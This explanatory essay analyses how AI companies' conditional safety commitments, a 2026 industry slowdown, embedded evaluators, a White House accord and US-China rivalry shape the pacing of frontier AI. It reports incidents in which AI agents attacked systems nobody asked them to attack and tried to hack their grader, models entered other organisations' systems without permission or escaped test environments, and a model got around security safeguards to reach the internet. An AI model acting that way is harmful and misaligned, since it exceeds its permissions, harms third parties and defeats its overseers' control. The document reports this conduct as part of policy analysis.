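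Under the new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It required its safeguards to remain stronger than the rival's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

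OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI has to make an announcement only when it lowers its requirements, so in principle a rival's carelessness could help weak safeguards pass without OpenAI telling anyone.

Google DeepMind set a vaguer condition in a February 2025 revision of its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not list conditions as OpenAI did. It reasoned that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company applies them.

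### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic began with a stricter promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which matched each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. The company said this implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. PC Gamer quoted those words when the pledge ended.

The pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote added in October 2024, six months before OpenAI's clause, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

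Anthropic dropped the pledge when it updated its policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the update the policy's most significant yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists differ most for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic plans to log its critical development work, use AI to search the logs for problems, and fund ambitious security research. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that nobody, including thieves backed by powerful states and the company's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

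Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December, explains why Anthropic won't promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because it expected careless rivals, before any had forced it to choose.

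Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Although the company had managed to introduce safeguards in May 2025, later ones might be impossible without help. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

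### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to the current policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. In these commitments, "highly capable" describes a model that passes Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
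| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | Safeguards that reduce risk at least as much as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is where players in a stag hunt get stuck. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and it made clear in April 2026 that it remains free to pause, but it has not promised to.

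If Anthropic goes ahead mainly because its own contribution to the danger is small compared with its rivals', its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause requires no comparable outside approval, but it does require OpenAI to remain more careful than the rival it is responding to, which Anthropic's rule does not.

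### What matching a rival can achieve

A company's promise to relax its safeguards if a rival does can help both companies stay careful. Suppose that in the table with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, pausing means keeping strict safeguards and racing means dropping them. Both companies start strict, and each will drop its safeguards if the other does, but takes a quarter of the race to notice and respond. A company that drops its safeguards first gets 3 for that quarter and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.25. It would have got 4 by staying strict.

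The clause also protects a company that wrongly trusts its rival. If the rival is careless from the start, the company gets 0 for the first quarter of the race and 2 after that, an average of 1.5 instead of 0. Starting strict is now the better choice if the company sees more than a 22% chance that its rival will also start strict, down from two thirds without the clause. Matching can deter a rival even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone racer gets 5, as long as the company responds before two thirds of the race is over.

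A promise to tighten safeguards once rivals have tightened theirs helps less at the start, because somebody has to go first. Two companies that each wait for strong evidence of the other's caution can both keep racing without breaking their promises. Players who copied each other in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game had a similar problem, since copying preserved caution only if both began cautiously. As written, OpenAI's clause starts from strict safeguards, whereas Anthropic's second commitment starts from whatever Anthropic is already doing. Anthropic's version has the advantage that a careless company cannot use it to get others to lower their safeguards.

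### One careless company among several

A single careless developer can trigger OpenAI's clause. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If they act independently, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. Anthropic's second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. If "strong evidence" means being 95% sure that all four are, Anthropic has to be about 98.7% sure of each. Adding rivals therefore makes it more likely that OpenAI can relax its safeguards and less likely that Anthropic has to tighten its own.

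As in the minimum-effort experiments, one member can lower the standard for the whole group. Requiring two careless rivals instead of one would reduce the chance of triggering the clause from 34% to 5% in this example, but the company would have to tolerate one careless rival.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer may do little to limit how far it can relax its safeguards. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and a careless rival scored 20, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 21 and still keep that promise. The main limit is the condition that relaxing them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

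How strict that condition is depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so once one such model is available, safeguards on equally or less capable models achieve less. Safeguards on a more capable model still help, and one model may be more capable than another even when both are rated High. The argument for relaxing safeguards is much weaker for loss of control, because each badly supervised system is a separate danger. If another company supervises its AI badly, that doesn't make it harmless for OpenAI to do the same. Yet OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking.

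Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose one company's careless release creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and five other companies each calculate that relaxing their own safeguards would add one percentage point. Each might consider that too little to matter, but if all five did so, the risk would rise to about 15%.

### Judging the conditions

Clauses like these require evidence that companies prefer to keep from one another. In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A rival with a policy like Anthropic's would need that kind of evidence to judge whether Anthropic was about to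 build a highly capable model. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and a rival that trusted METR might rely on those.

Even a company with full access to its own data can find the threshold hard to judge. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported METR's calculation that private figures in Anthropic's August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just under the required two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

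On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications. Its commitment to delay when it leads would also require clear evidence that no competitor was about to build a similar model, which a company only slightly ahead is unlikely to have.

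### OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the opposite kind of condition. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI said it made this commitment because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions.

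The promise would help most in a close race, where, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes less care. If the closest rival joined the leader, the leader could slow down without that rival overtaking it, though other rivals that had made no such promise might still do so. The company that stopped competing would also get more than the payoff of 0 that a lone pauser gets, because it would have a part in the successful project.

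Before acting on the promise in its charter, OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was closer to AGI and careful enough. Amodei's suggestion at Davos that AGI might be one or two years away could satisfy the time limit, but OpenAI would still have to concede that it was behind. If every company trusts its own safety work more than its rivals', no rival will seem careful enough. The promise was still in the charter on OpenAI's website in 2025, and there is no public record of OpenAI acting on it.

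### Use, revision and trust

There is also no public record of a company invoking a clause that lets it relax its safeguards because of a rival, and OpenAI did the opposite with its Astra model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described early evidence that Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI therefore accepted substantial overhead while its competitors carried on, although one case is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival took the lead by avoiding that overhead.

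The rating also showed how quickly a policy can become outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still pointing readers to the April 2025 version when it confirmed Astra's rating. The rewrite that Constantin reported may also change the clause on rivals.

Critics doubt that the existing clause would restrain OpenAI much. Fortune (2025) reported objections soon after it appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the framework more broadly. The safety group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025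 post, called the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. If the normal standard is that loose, outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had lowered it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic broke its word when it rewrote the policy in February, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If rivals reached the same conclusion, they would put little trust in published promises, and the rewrite would make cooperation harder even if Anthropic worked as carefully as before.

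Anthropic defends the old policy by saying it did much of what it was meant to do. It pushed the company to build stronger safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This pressure changes the payoffs, since a careless company loses staff and perhaps customers, so it can work even between companies that don't trust each other. But the main evidence for its strength is Amodei's own account. He also admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

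This kind of pressure is probably strong enough to spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to make a company accept a long delay. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed a training run.

Any of these companies can also avoid a condition by rewriting it. At Anthropic, a change needs the board's approval after consultation with the trust, but the company does not have to publish the new text before the day it takes effect. When Eisenhower let the American commitment to suspend nuclear tests lapse, he promised to give notice before resuming them. A required notice period of several months would give rivals and governments time to respond before a company's safeguards changed.

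## The 2026 agreement among AI companies to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several competing AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. They announced no common speed, starting date or penalty, but over the next three months some of the companies let in outside evaluators and postponed training. The leaders used "safety" to mean protection from technological disaster, but a company that slows down becomes more vulnerable to exploitation, because a rival can use the time to overtake it.

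### From a staff petition to a shared position

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 of them had signed by late July. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

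The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They asked only that the American government support an international effort to build tools for pacing, which means developing AI at a speed that lets safety work keep up. Someone who wanted to go at full speed for the time being could also have signed.

In August, OpenAI slowed some of its own training after an accident. During an internal test of hacking ability in July, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed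 on hold, while smaller runs continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every company to act as if the incident had been its own.

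A shared warning, such as an accident that everybody sees, can help by bringing the companies' estimates of the danger closer together, which private fears cannot do.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that "an extra year or two" could now greatly reduce the risk.

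Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and other prominent figures said that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Two company heads had said something similar at Davos in January, and by mid-September this was close to a common position.

### What saying it in public adds

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

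Suppose two companies have the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 from the first section, so each will pause only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will. Each learns privately that the other would like to slow down. But company A thinks there is only an even chance that B has heard the same about A, and expects B to race if B hasn't. A is therefore at most 50% confident that B will pause, so A races. B reasons the same way, so both race even though each knows that the other would rather slow down.

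If both publicly say what they want, that doubt disappears, much as a publicly announced bonus helped Brandts and Cooper's student firms recover together.

Like the Davos remarks, Altman's endorsement doesn't show whether OpenAI would hold back if its rivals had already done so. The statements were also not binding, and the July signatories commented in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

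### A lawsuit built on public statements

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 September that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. The consumers alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI, and they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The complaint includes Amodei's written remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) mentions the possible harm to paying subscribers.

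The lawsuit shows a conflict between competition law and what companies must do to escape a race that is a stag hunt. Each company has to convince the others that it will slow down if they do, but the more convincing its assurances are, the more they look like one side of an agreement.

AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that established companies want to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but also proposed a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

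Some lawyers doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests and offers several routes with different levels of protection and oversight. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

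The legal difficulty depends on the step, and Felstead's analysis implies that it is greatest for a speed limit that the companies negotiate among themselves. Such a limit would also deal most directly with their doubts about one another.

The charge about newcomers is a separate question, because companies could sincerely fear a disaster and also profit from a slowdown. In the 4, 3, 2, 0 example, if charging customers more during a joint pause raised the pause's value to both companies from 4 to 4.5, the trust threshold would fall from 67% to 57%. The companies would find it easier to cooperate, at their customers' expense, so their willingness to cooperate is not evidence of good motives.

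Whether a slowdown protects established companies depends on which developers it restrains. The waiting period that Anthropic adopted in November applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company behind the leaders could catch up without waiting. If even the smallest developers had to pay for audits, the requirement would favour the companies best able to afford them.

### The White House accord

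On 29 September President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (called SpaceXAI in other reports) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

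| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The company's own controls | Monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems |
| An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these and make sure the company fixes any problems |

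The rule about hacking followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could comply with all four layers and still train new models as fast as its computers allowed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which gives them a place to raise concerns about one another. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

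Trump's resistance to new rules was one of the main obstacles to anything stronger. ABC News linked his resistance to White House fears of losing the US lead over China, and Trump said at the signing that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" and seemed to treat the matter as settled.

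The accord leaves room for later laws, and the politics may change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, wrote at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. The states had so far done most of the regulating. Amodei wants any federal law to let them go further in most areas.

### Evaluators inside the companies

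In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anybody else. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and they would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Altman called this a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

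Both companies had published terms by mid-November. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

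These terms affect how useful evaluators are to a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, evaluators help by shortening the time in which a company can race undetected. A delay before publication lengthens that time. Redactions may matter less, as long as evaluators can still state whether a company has kept its word.

METR's presence in both companies could be especially useful, because an organisation that both trust could tell each whether the other was keeping its promises without revealing trade secrets. But under the published terms, the evaluators assess how each company manages risk, and neither company has promised the other to keep to any particular speed, so METR has no such promise to check.

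Amodei called evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to pacing, which is plausible once a company has made a commitment. But evaluators cannot make a company slow down. If they report that its rivals have slowed down, the company will follow only if it is in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do.

### Who gave something up

OpenAI delayed training again in September, this time of its most powerful models. Lotz reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security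 of its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects.

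| Company | What it said or signed | What it changed in its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three-step plan, accord | Embedded evaluators, training delay, 14-day wait, staff moved to alignment |
| OpenAI | Support for slowing, accord | Embedded evaluators, training delays in August and September |
| SpaceXAI | Support for slowing, accord | No known delay |
| Google | Accord | No known delay |
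| Meta | Accord | No known delay |

OpenAI's delays are weaker evidence of cooperation than they seem, because both followed failures in its own systems. A company may stop to repair a dangerous product whatever its rivals are doing. Players in the race game had a similar reason for caution, since a setback hurt only the company that took the risk. OpenAI was also still expanding its business. On the day its president signed the accord, the company launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent. Basu also notes a *New York Times* report that executives had earlier dismissed internal safety warnings.

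Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted Anthropic's delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so the company also had a commercial reason to wait.

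One reader of that post suspected that the delay didn't set Anthropic back, because the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the company's original schedule with how it used its computers in those six weeks.

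The answer matters because rivals learn something new from a delay only if it requires a sacrifice. Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to have stag hunt payoffs or prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If 60% of companies with stag hunt payoffs would accept such a delay, and only 10% of those with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would, then seeing the rival accept one raises the estimated chance that it has stag hunt payoffs from 50% to 86%. At the rates in Charness's experiment, a promise to cooperate raised it only to about 55%. If the delay requires no sacrifice, both kinds of company will announce one and the estimate stays at 50%.

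A third reader, RogerDearnaley, explained why Anthropic might delay but refuse to stop. Suppose it believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does. It would then expect stopping alone to make the world more dangerous. But several companies could believe this about themselves, and each would continue for the sake of safety.

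Stock market listings add to the pressure. ABC News cited the two companies' planned listings as a reason to doubt that they would slow down, since shareholders expect growth. OpenAI postponed its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, and its prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay.

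A stock market listing therefore didn't prevent a six-week delay, though shareholders would find a year's delay much harder to accept. Being listed may even make some announcements more believable, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its plans.

Amodei counts on a "race to the top" to spread Anthropic's example. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so draws its rivals into that race as well. He considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in front, Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to stay in front.

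If the other companies don't follow, the delays will also let them catch up, which adds to the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but not in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how long these steps would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates for Anthropic's 14-day wait and for the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require.

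| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are uncertain and depend on the waits remaining in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

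A waiting period slows research by making researchers use older AI. With a wait of 14 days, the models that help with the research are always at least two weeks out of date, which delays the first milestone by about two weeks. Slower research then produces weaker AI research assistants, which slows the next stage too, so the second milestone is delayed by more.

Postponing one training run does much less. The project's model puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues, so the AI that Anthropic starts training in January can benefit from whatever its researchers learn before then. Amodei could still be right that six weeks is a long time in business, because customers will have to wait for the product, and the lost sales matter to a rival judging Anthropic's sincerity. But the two or three days matter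 more to somebody hoping to postpone dangerous AI.

By these estimates, the voluntary 14-day wait and training delay would together gain about a month at most, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even the legal waiting period would delay the second milestone by less than half a year. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, postponing the automation of AI research by a year would require a waiting period of at least a year.

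Lifland thinks even Amodei's target is too low. He believes that reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause and believes developers can make the risks very small through the right choices. They disagree partly about how hard alignment is, and better coordination between companies would not resolve that disagreement.

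### Waiting periods and computing caps in law

A company that waits alone loses ground to those that don't, which may be why Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. A law would remove that disadvantage. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a dangerous model, or its training and use inside the company.

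Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period. Companies have long used AI for routine parts of research, such as writing code to filter data, and he doesn't want to forbid that. At the other extreme, an AI system might build its successor without any human understanding how, and the successor might do the same. With a waiting period, a regulator doesn't have to decide exactly where between these extremes the danger begins, but it still has to judge which models are significantly more capable than earlier ones. It also has to separate research on capabilities from research on safety, though the two often use the same tools.

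Lifland supports the first three elements and thinks the waiting period is promising but should be longer. He disagrees with Amodei about what else should set the pace. Amodei would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until their safety and security caught up. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, makes a related proposal, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants AI developers to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

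The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Its main objection to blocking models based on risk assessments is that the science is too immature, so the decisions would rest on disputed judgments. Anthropic's conflicting statements in November about its threshold for automating research support this objection.

Computing power is easier to measure than the danger of an AI system. An inspector can confirm that a company is under a cap on computing power by counting its chips and the hours they run, without learning what the company has discovered. Rivals would therefore trust a cap more readily than a promise to be careful, just as nuclear powers more readily trusted a ban on tests that their own instruments could detect.

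A cap has weaknesses too. If companies learn to do the same research with half as much computing each year, a regulator would have to halve the cap every year to keep the amount of research constant. Companies also use the same chips to serve customers and to study safety, so an inspector would have to check what each chip was doing as well as count the chips. And a cap slows harmless research along with dangerous research, whereas a well-judged limit on capability would not.

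Either kind of limit could start in one country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level appears within a jurisdiction. The group's published scenario for the years to 2040 puts an international deal before serious domestic regulation, but the group now suggests that the reverse order may be better. American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at once, so none of them would have to trust the others to act first.

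## Slowing down between the United States and China

No authority can pass a law that binds both the United States and China. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the stag hunt to explain why states without a common authority may arm against each other even though all would rather disarm. In his account, each state's first choice is for all to disarm, followed by being the only one armed, then an arms race, and last, being disarmed while others are armed. States may arm because they fear that last outcome. Similarly, a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase a rabbit instead of helping to hunt the stag, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

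For a state, safety from exploitation means that no rival can dominate it, and safety from technological disaster means mainly that nobody loses control of a very powerful AI.

Unlike Rousseau's hunters, states also face the security dilemma of Jervis's title, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less secure. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten German trade and colonies. Leaders who overlook this take a rival's alarm as proof that the rival has bad intentions. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, said that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth".

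American writing about AI can cause the same alarm in Beijing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes an essay in which Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Even a Chinese government with no wish to attack anyone could see this proposal as a threat.

### Telling defence from attack

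Jervis described four possible worlds, depending on whether military technology gives defence the advantage over attack and whether other states can tell a defensive force from an offensive one.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell defence from attack** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may find policies that suit them all |
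| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

Both answers can be favourable, as they were for missiles on submarines. The submarines are hard to find, and their missiles are not the main weapon against other submarines. A country could therefore build as many as it wanted for retaliation without threatening its rival's ability to retaliate, and the rival had no military need to match them.

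Defensive uses of AI are hard to tell from offensive ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help one engineer repair them and another break in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report from June 2026 that Anthropic, a leading advocate of slowing down, had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

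Whether AI favours attack is harder to judge, because that depends on systems nobody has built. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several possibilities that would favour attack: a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, technology that locates hidden nuclear submarines, and a missile shield that leaves a rival unable to retaliate. If superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) made these possible, states would be in the doubly dangerous world.

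Governments can also mistakenly act as if they were in that world. Before the First World War, most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, although trenches and machine guns had given defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their weapons. A government that believes a short lead in AI will be decisive has the same reason to race whether or not the belief is true.

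### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman respond to calls for an American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project in 2024. The case for it assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, but say that they would make a race disastrous.

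The first danger is war. If China saw that it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent, it might attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was coming, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could still win. But if China didn't understand, there would be no race to win. Secrecy is unlikely for a project of that size, and a race that China thought it could win would be too close to leave time for safety. Without better security, Chinese spies could steal the work and erase the American lead, but security that kept them out would give China more reason to attack.

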